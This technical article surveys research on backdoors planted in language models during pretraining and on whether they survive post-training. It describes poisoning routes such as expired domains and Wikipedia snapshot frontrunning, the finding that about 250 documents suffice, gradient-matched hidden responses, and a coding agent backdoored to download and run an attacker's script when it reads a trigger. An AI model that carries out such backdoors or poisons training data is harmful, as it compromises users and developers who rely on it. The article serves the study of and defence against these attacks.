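# Backdoors planted in pretraining and inherited by every model post-trained from the same base

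## Base models, their post-trained variants and planted backdoors

A pretraining backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a language model during the first and largest stage of its training, and that appears only when the model's input contains a particular signal. Developers usually train this base model further before deploying it, often several times and in different ways, and release the resulting models as separate products, each of which may carry the backdoor. Whether models built from the same base can serve as backups for one another depends on whether the later training removes the backdoor.

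### From raw text to a deployed model

Pretraining optimizes one thing: the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a document, given the tokens before it. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

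The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning from trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. The loss is computed the same way for planted documents as for genuine ones, so the model learns to predict both.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are public. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, went on with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finished with another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. What comes out is the base model. It holds most of what its descendants will know, but it continues text rather than answering requests. (The boundary is a little blurred in practice: the middle stage deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning,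 to prepare the ground for what came next.)

Post-training is all the training a base model receives after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token loss as pretraining to example responses, so the model learns to imitate them. Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to people's judgements of which response is better, then train the original model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a scoring model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began.

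Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest harmlessly. It is usually SFT or preference training on safety data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained poisoned models to see what a clean pipeline would remove. They used one public safety dataset twice, first for SFT on its preferred responses and then for DPO on its response pairs.

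Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks trains a model to score higher on an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly. The model attempts each task several times, and the update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Hu and colleagues ended their pipeline with this step, using 200 command-line tasks and 16 attempts at each, because they were building agents, which are models that issue commands and use tools as well as writing replies.

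A post-training run's recipe is its data, methods, order and settings. Recipes vary more than the standard list of stages suggests. For example, three of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family, went through SFT after reinforcement learning.

### One base, many descendants

Cost is a strong reason to share a base. Ettinger and colleagues report that training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from start to finish took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days for pretraining and its follow-on stages and about nine for post-training. A developer who already has a base can make another product from it for a fraction of the original cost. The Olmo team made three kinds of variant this way. One writes out its reasoning before it answers, another answers directly, and the third went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, without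 SFT or preference training.

A base model and the product built on it often come from different companies. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding agent called Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company took the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued pretraining on a mix dominated by code. A short SFT phase followed, and then large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in an imitation of Cursor's own software. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, publicly congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Composer 2.5 started from the same weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so Kimi K2.5 has at least two descendants at Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor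 is training its next model from scratch.

According to its technical report, Cursor chose its base model by testing how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about coding and how well it kept track of changing state, and by considering inference performance. These are sensible criteria for ability, but they would not expose a base whose planted behaviour doesn't appear on ordinary inputs. Hu and colleagues found that the poisoned models they trained did about as well on standard benchmarks as clean ones.

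### Variety as a safeguard

A developer might keep several variants of one base model, each post-trained with a different recipe, so that they don't all fail in the same way. One variant might review another's work, or be held in reserve to replace the main model if it misbehaves. This strategy is based on the assumption that failures mostly originate in post-training, which is reasonable for some failures. A badly fitted reward model or a careless batch of example responses will damage only the variant whose recipe included it.

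Every variant starts from the base model's parameters, so changing the post-training does not replace a compromised base. A backdoor in those parameters could make several variants fail through one shared fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Counting the variants as separate safeguards would then overstate the protection by an amount that depends on how often they inherit the backdoor. When one model reviews another's work, both may also read the same file, and a trigger in that file would reach both at once.

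One clean variant may be enough for the strategy to work, provided the developer lets a single variant's disagreement stop the action.

### What counts as a backdoor, and as a success

Data poisoning means placing chosen content in training data to change what the trained model does. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts such attacks by whether they aim to degrade the model's overall performance, change particular outputs, or install a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a rare string that the attacker later puts where the model will read it, or ordinary text that occurs in inputs anyway. The behaviour the attacker wants it to produce is called the target behaviour. In published experiments, target behaviours range from producing gibberish to disclosing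 a confidential prompt to, in agents, running a command the attacker chose. Poisoning can also change what the model asserts to every user, but without a trigger this is not a backdoor.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it for a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x \oplus \delta) = a^*]\big],$$

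where $x$ is an ordinary input, $x \oplus \delta$ is the same input with the trigger $\delta$ added, $a^*$ is the target behaviour, and the bracket counts 1 when the model produces that behaviour and 0 otherwise. ASR is thus the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works. The same calculation with $x$ alone gives the false triggering rate, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs to keep near zero. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add a check on precision: they try strings that resemble the trigger and count how often the model rightly ignores them.

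Language models choose their output partly at random, so one triggered prompt can produce the target behaviour on one run and not on the next. Single-attempt ASR is the share of individual outputs that contain it. Hu and colleagues give that figure but lead with a different one. They drew 32 outputs for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 contained the malicious command. The two measures are far apart. These are the results for their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, after all post-training, using their more effective poison design:

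| Trigger | ASR, single attempt | ASR, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% |

No simple formula converts one column into the other. If every rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each draw, the backdoor would fire at least once in 32 draws on $1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32}$, or about 44%, of prompts, but the measured figure is 10.5%. Averaging over three training runs explains a little of the gap, but most of it must arise because the backdoor fires repeatedly on a minority of prompts and not once in 32 draws on the others.

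Hu and colleagues defend the more generous measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and many users, while the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attacker with many chances, but the single-attempt figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a working model and its reviewer would both fail on the same occasion. The difference also limits comparison between studies. Zhan and colleagues drew one output for each of 100 triggered inputs, so a result of 20% in their study and 20% in the right-hand column above describe quite different backdoors.

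Poisoning is persistent if it still has a measurable effect after later training on clean data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by comparing poisoned and unpoisoned models after SFT and DPO. Even a backdoor whose success rate falls from nearly 100% to a few per cent counts as persistent, so the size of the remaining effect matters as much as whether the backdoor persists.

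### Three ways to compromise a base

An outsider can publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. This attacker fully controls the wording of the documents and partly controls their number. Hu and colleagues cap the amount at 0.1% of the corpus, though Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents were enough for a simple target behaviour. The outsider does not know the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) or the rest of the data, and cannot decide when the documents come up in training. The outsider also does not know the chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking in a conversation, which the developer will introduce only in post-training. The attack must work despite these unknowns, and the outsider cannot test it on the real model first.

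Insiders and suppliers have a much easier task. Someone with access to the training corpus can choose how much poison goes in and where. A supplier of finished weights can train the backdoor in directly, measure it, and check that the model still behaves normally before handing it over. Zhan and colleagues study such a supplier, who knows what kind of work the developer's agent will do and what software will connect it to its tools, but cannot access the developer's training data or influence the SFT and reinforcement learning that follow. They cite Composer 2 as an example of one party post-training weights that another party produced, not as an example of an attack.

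Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that researchers know less about how feasible this would be. Poison in one variant's SFT data reaches that variant and any model later trained from it, while poison in the base model's corpus or weights can reach every variant.

In the remaining case, an already compromised model writes training data for another model. Developers now routinely use models to write training data. The SFT data for *K2-Horizon* came mainly from two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for the main part of that stage the developers trained on all of it without removing failed attempts. Such a filter would have checked only whether each task was completed correctly. The original attacker has the least control in this case, because they influence only what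 the compromised model writes, not the questions the new developer gives it, the filtering, or the other data in the mix. The attacker may no longer be active by then. The widespread use of model-written training data does not establish that backdoors spread through it.

### One recipe and every recipe

However a backdoor was planted, the developer's later training acts on it, and results from one post-training recipe do not carry over to another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during SFT worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. DPO on clean data then deactivated it, after which a reward model's scores for responses with and without the trigger overlapped. When Hu and colleagues applied DPO on clean data to a backdoor planted in pretraining, its success rate hardly changed. The two experiments differ in when the poison was introduced, the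 target behaviour and the data, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. Even so, any claim that a backdoor "survives post-training" needs to specify which post-training was used.

An experimenter can find out whether a planted behaviour survives one recipe by post-training a poisoned base once and testing the result. Hu and colleagues did this, sending every poisoned base through the same pipeline. Finding out whether the behaviour survives all the recipes a developer uses requires post-training a single poisoned base in several ways and giving each variant the same triggered inputs, because one recipe that removes the backdoor would leave the developer with one clean model.

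## How poisoned text gets into pretraining data, and how little is needed

An outsider's poisoned text has to get into the training corpus before any post-training can act on it. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes one such corpus, an open English collection of 3,059 billion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built for its early OLMo models. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 81% of it, and most of the rest is code from GitHub and posts from Reddit. Checking its roughly 4.4 billion documents at one per second would take a person 138 years, so developers rely on automatic filters, which mostly target foreign-language pages, boilerplate, toxic passages and duplicates rather than deliberately poisoned text.

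An attacker who only posts text online can't be sure it will end up in the training data. The first stage of Soldaini and colleagues' processing discarded 84% of the Common Crawl material by size, largely pages in other languages and repeated headers and menus. Most earlier research assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to ensure that poisoned text gets in, one using expired web domains and the other using Wikipedia's public snapshots.

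### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Large datasets of captioned images usually consist of a list of web addresses, because distributing the images raises storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images separately. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and choose what later downloads will contain. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator who compiled the list and the developer who uses it see different content. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets.

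To check that the attack would reach someone, the researchers also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a copy of LAION-400M on their own machines and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

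Text corpora are less exposed to this trick. Dolma contains the text itself, so a developer who downloads it gets what the curators collected. An expired domain matters earlier, when a crawler revisits the address and collects the new owner's text. Carlini and colleagues consider Common Crawl harder to protect than a list of images, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no curator who could notice a malicious change.

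Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and publishes periodic snapshots instead, and a snapshot made before the correction permanently preserves the vandalized version. The snapshot jobs copied articles in a fixed order on known dates, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a job would copy a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. They call an attack that uses such a prediction frontrunning.

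To estimate how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter, they made no edits of their own and used 18 months of edit history. An edit gets into the snapshot if it comes before the copy and no editor reverts it in between. For an attacker who edits every article in the set $D$ once, shifted by a time $a$ from its predicted moment of copying, the expected share of successful edits is

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - r_i(a)\big)\, e_i(a),$$

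where $r_i(a)$ is the probability that an editor reverts the change to article $i$ before the copy, and $e_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes early enough and 0 if it comes too late. Editing earlier makes $e_i$ more likely to be 1 but gives editors more time. With cautious assumptions about both, the best choice of $a$ gave 0.065, or 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

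The estimate makes conservative assumptions about timing, but its other assumptions favor the attacker. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans abusers, and Carlini and colleagues think that poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen. A patient attacker targeting only a few hundred articles would have less to fear from those limits and could try again at the next snapshot.

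Some of these weaknesses have fixes. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six image datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader reject any file that has changed since the curator indexed it. The check also rejects many harmless files. In one dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals. Most of the changed images had been altered for innocent reasons such as resizing. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day or so and applying trusted editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind the site, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the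 snapshots.

Wikipedia is only one route into pretraining data. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Graf, Hajishirzi and others, *Pretraining data can be poisoned through computational propaganda*, found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

It is harder to establish whether anyone has used such a route. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains in two image datasets that had changed owner and whose pictures had then changed. In one dataset, the only match was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image. In the other, they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset at the time. This is weak evidence about text, because the search covered one method of attack on image collections in 2022 and would not detect someone who publishes poisoned prose on a site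 they have always owned.

### From 6.5% of Wikipedia to a share of the corpus

Zhang and colleagues turned the Wikipedia estimate into a share of a whole pretraining corpus. They took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of the OLMo data and multiplied:

$$0.065 \times 0.043 \approx 0.0028.$$

They report this as up to 0.27%, and Souly and colleagues repeat the figure. It appears to rest on a misreading. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 *billion* tokens for Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, count the same corpus with a different tokenizer and get 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, again 0.14%. The product is then

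$$0.065 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.00009,$$

or about 0.009% of the corpus, some thirty times less than the published number.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because developers often repeat Wikipedia during training and other sites copy its articles. It could also be lower, because the 6.5% is a share of articles, and the multiplication treats every token of an altered article as poison. An attacker might add only a paragraph, since an editor would more easily spot a wholly replaced article.

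The correction weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that an attacker could plausibly control 0.1% of a corpus, the rate in most of their experiments. They relied on the 0.27% figure, and after the correction Wikipedia alone would not supply 0.1%. This does little to reassure a developer, though, if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and not their share of the corpus. Even 0.009% of Dolma is about 280 million tokens, spread over some 400,000 articles.

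### The same 250 documents at every size

Until 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to produce more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents and increasing the amount of clean text.

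The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularized it, makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of data, giving eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

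Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is $e^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the pretraining loss on that text. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to choose among at each step, so it is low for sensible prose and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues judged that the text was visibly damaged when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

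With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It worked with 500 as well. With 100 they saw no success. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain $250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$ tokens, and their share of the data shrinks as the model grows:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
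|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from top to bottom, while the result stays about the same. The backdoor also took hold at similar points in training across model sizes, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents. At any given fraction of the run, all the models had read the same number of poisoned documents.

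These were base models, and Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They did not assess whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The figure of 250 is therefore only the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor in a base model.

It is also unclear how far the constant count extends. The larger models in the table read more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, which might compensate. Only the runs on half and double data separate these two effects, and they vary the amount of clean text by a factor of four. Developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Groeneveld and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 2.46 trillion tokens, about 350 per parameter, and the Olmo 3 corpus is larger still. In a corpus of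 5.9 trillion tokens, 250 documents of this length would make up about one token in 14 million, a far smaller share than any Souly and colleagues tested.

Their fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dilution. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack success rate (ASR). The same held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through the company's public fine-tuning service. This is good support for the claim, because a hundredfold dilution had little effect at a fixed model size, and the target behaviour was more useful than gibberish. But fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so the backdoor has much less time to fade.

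### Density and order

In pretraining, a model processes documents in batches and makes a single update from each batch, based on the average across its documents. To test whether the way poison is spread across batches matters, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poisoned data. The target behaviour this time was to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

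The number of poisoned samples the model had trained on again mattered most. In runs of equal length with overall poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, models reached a similar attack success rate (ASR) once they had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even though those with lower poison rates had by then trained on much more clean text. The models also kept to English when the trigger was absent, even if a similar string appeared in its place.

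Density made a difference at the high end. When poisoned samples crowded into the same batches, the model needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that what counts is the number of successive updates that include poison. The standard update shows why this is plausible:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{x \in \text{batch } t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, \theta_t),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\ell$ is the loss on one sample. All the poison in one batch contributes to one update, calculated at the same parameters $\theta_t$. If 500 poisoned samples arrive five to a batch, the model makes 100 poisoned updates, each starting from where the previous ones left it. If they arrive fifty to a batch, it makes ten. Souly and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and they don't expect such crowding in a real attack.

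Poisoned documents placed at random rarely share a batch, so the attacker doesn't need to space them out. With batches of about 4 million tokens, the size Groeneveld and colleagues used, a corpus of 260 billion tokens makes 65,000 batches, and nearly all of 250 randomly placed documents would land in different ones. The model would make about 250 poisoned updates, and adding clean text would only lengthen the gaps between them. If the hypothesis is right, this partly explains why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

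Long gaps without poison could still matter, because clean training weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, then continued with only clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the ASR slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data, but not in a simple way. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three arrangements to compare, they don't draw a general rule.

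An outsider whose documents land at random positions is partly protected from this, because a few of them will appear near the end of pretraining. The developer may then train further on selected, high-quality data, as the Olmo 3 team did. Hu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how such a stage affects the poison.

### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor for agents that requires the model to produce one exact command in the right setting. They used 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare-string trigger. After post-training, their model with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

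Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues for a far weaker effect, but the two attacks used similar amounts of text. Hu and colleagues' poison made up 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' documents were shorter, at around 200 tokens each. Whether to measure the size of an attack in documents or in tokens is therefore an open question, although the hypothesis about successive updates is a reason to count documents.

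The 1.4% also comes from a single training run, and it reflects both how hard the behaviour was to plant and how post-training affected it. Hu and colleagues could not easily separate the two, because their base models had not yet learned the chat format in which the behaviour appears. They also did not vary the size of the corpus, so their experiment does not test whether the required count stays constant for harder behaviours. They considered production-scale models beyond their resources, but expect the vulnerability there to be at least as severe.

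### A planted response that never appears in the corpus

In all these attacks the poisoned documents contain the trigger, and usually the target behaviour too, so a developer who knew what to look for could search the corpus for them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a planted response that does not appear in its training data. They wanted the owner of a dataset to be able to tell whether someone else's model had trained on it.

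The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both sequences of random tokens, and publishes neither. A numerical search then looks for other texts that would change the model's parameters in the same direction as the secret would. If $\nabla_\theta L_s$ is the gradient of the loss on the secret response given the secret prompt, and $\nabla_\theta L_p$ is the gradient of the loss on a candidate text, the search maximizes

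$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_s,\ \nabla_\theta L_p\big).$$

A value near 1 would mean that a training step on the candidate text changes the parameters in nearly the same way as a step on the secret. Enough such steps teach the model the secret, even though the model never sees it.

Bouaziz and colleagues constructed the texts with one trained model, mixed them into a corpus, and pretrained a new model on it from a different random starting point. They did this with models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on 5 to 10 billion tokens. For the 360-million-parameter model, the poison was 0.003% of the data, or about 150,000 tokens. In another test with a single secret, 0.001% was enough. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

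The main result is a p-value below $10^{-55}$, so a model that had never trained on the poison would have almost no chance of matching the secret so well. A response token counts as a match if it is among the model's likeliest next tokens, up to the top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20, so even four matches out of four would have a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ by chance. The test shows beyond reasonable doubt that the model learned the association, but it does not measure how often the model would write the response, so the result is not comparable with an attack success rate (ASR). Putting the secret directly into the corpus was more effective than the indirect method.

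This result means that a developer can search the corpus for a suspicious trigger, or for a response the model has been caught giving, and find nothing even though the corpus is the source. Other filters may work better. Text produced by a numerical search over tokens probably doesn't read like ordinary prose, and Bouaziz and colleagues inserted each text repeatedly, so removing duplicates would reduce the amount of poison. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and tokenizer. Outsiders usually don't know these for an unreleased model, but anyone can look them up for an open model family, and if the developer keeps the same design, an attacker can prepare poison for the next release in advance.

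## Experiments that poison pretraining and then post-train the model

The 250-document result concerns base models, and few people use a base model directly. To find out whether a planted behaviour reaches a product, researchers have to put poison into pretraining, post-train the model on clean data, and only then test for the behaviour. Every dose and every model size needs its own pretraining run, so such experiments are rare. Zhang and colleagues ran the first in 2024. Souly and colleagues added a small one in an appendix to their 2025 paper, and Hu and colleagues took poisoned models through a whole agent pipeline in October 2026. Side by side, the results seem to conflict:

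| Study | Model size | Poison | Clean post-training | Target behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | SFT, DPO | Gibberish | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts; still clear at a 0.001% dose |
| | | 0.1% | SFT, DPO | Leaking the prompt | Persisted |
| | | 0.1% | SFT, DPO | Altered beliefs, no trigger | Persisted |
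| | | 0.1% | SFT, DPO | Complying with harmful requests | Did not measurably persist |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | A short poisoned stretch of resumed pretraining | SFT against the target behaviour | Switching to German | Fell to near zero |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Issuing the attacker's command | Persisted; at 4 billion, 92.7% for an ordinary-text trigger and 10.5% for a rare string, in at least one of 32 attempts |

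The measures differ from row to row, so the percentages don't rank the attacks.

### Four target behaviours through SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues used the OLMo training code to pretrain models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma. They trained a separate set of models for each target behaviour. The poison was fake conversations in which the assistant showed that behaviour. Because an outside attacker can't know which chat template the developer will choose, the researchers wrote these conversations in the templates of five other models and used a different template for post-training.

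For SFT, the researchers used OpenAssistant, a public collection of helpful conversations, and the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired responses for training models to be helpful and harmless. Some of those preferred responses are unsafe, so they first removed the ones a safety classifier flagged. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

Of the planted behaviors, writing gibberish survived post-training best. The researchers counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was above 100. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their responses were indistinguishable from a clean model's by perplexity.

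This was also the only behaviour for which they tried smaller doses. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents for the same behaviour, totalling 420,000 tokens, or a little under half as many. The models trained on those documents were not post-trained, so the million-token result is the closest evidence that a backdoor of roughly that size would survive post-training and be present in a chatbot.

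Measuring leaked prompts is harder, because a clean model also leaks its prompt to a user who asks cleverly. For a prompt $p$ and ten outputs $y_1, \dots, y_{10}$, the researchers computed

$$\text{leakage}(p) = \max_{1 \le i \le 10} \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(p, y_i)}{|p|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest run of tokens that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both texts. This is the share of the prompt that the worst of the ten outputs gives away. They compared poisoned models given the trigger with clean models given a handwritten request designed to extract the prompt. The trigger extracted more at every size except 604 million parameters, and its lead grew as the attacker drew more outputs.

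The altered beliefs needed no trigger. The researchers picked 100 comparisons, half between commercial products and half between facts such as the heights of mountains, and poisoned the corpus in favor of one side of each. On questions that were not in the poisoned data, the post-trained models more often assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite. The test compares two sentences the researchers supplied, so it measures which one the model favors but not how often a user would read the false claim.

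The jailbreak did not work. Its poisoned conversations showed an assistant complying with harmful requests when the trigger was present, but after post-training a safety classifier found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. However, the poisoned models often answered triggered requests with repetitive or incoherent text, while the clean model replied normally. Post-training had therefore not erased the link between the trigger and abnormal output, even if that output was useless to an attacker. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models never learned to converse coherently from so little poisoned dialogue, and that a jailbreak requires more poisoned samples than the other behaviours.

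### Training directly against the planted behaviour

The experiment by Souly and colleagues is narrower. They started from their Pythia models, which they had poisoned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoning took place only during short stretches of resumed pretraining. German stood in for a harmful response, so they mimicked safety training by teaching the models to answer in English even when the user writes in German. They assembled 2,000 German questions with English answers for this. A developer could write such examples without knowing the trigger, but would have to know or guess the target behaviour.

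Fine-tuning on the 2,000 examples took 250 updates and brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. Pythia is a base model not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers ran the test both on Pythia directly and after instruction tuning it on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with responses. The ASR ended near zero either way, which suggests that the German questions caused the drop.

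They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning. Between 50 and 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably. With 100 or more, the attack success rate was below 30% but not zero.

Ordinary clean text was far less effective at removing the backdoor. In another experiment, the same team poisoned Pythia with five batches near the end of its pretraining, then finished the original training schedule on clean data. After about 995 more updates of 1,024 sequences each, or roughly two billion tokens, the backdoor still worked some of the time. The comparison is loose because the two runs used different training settings, but the gap is large enough that the content of the clean data probably matters more than the amount.

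Souly and colleagues write in their summary that the pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training". This finding doesn't extend to realistic safety training, because they built their dataset to undo one known behaviour. Later papers sometimes cite the work for the opposite conclusion. Hu and colleagues, for example, credit it and Zhang and colleagues with showing that behaviours planted in pretraining survive SFT and DPO, although Souly and colleagues did not use DPO.

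### An agent that issues the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues came closest to building a product. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and trained three copies of each poisoned model from different random seeds. They aimed to make the models write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Another model judged that more than 93% of a sample of the agents' commands would run as written.

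The SFT data had about 144,000 examples. Nearly half were shell commands and coding help, and the rest were general instructions, reasoning and safety responses. DPO and reinforcement learning came after SFT.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger, ordinary text and a rare string. The ordinary text was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The rare string was placed in a snippet of surrounding text, such as a chat message or a log, attached to an unrelated shell task. This imitates a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it.

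For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The rates for a single attempt follow the same course at a lower level:

| Trigger and model size | Single attempt, after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | At least one of 32, at the end |
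|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
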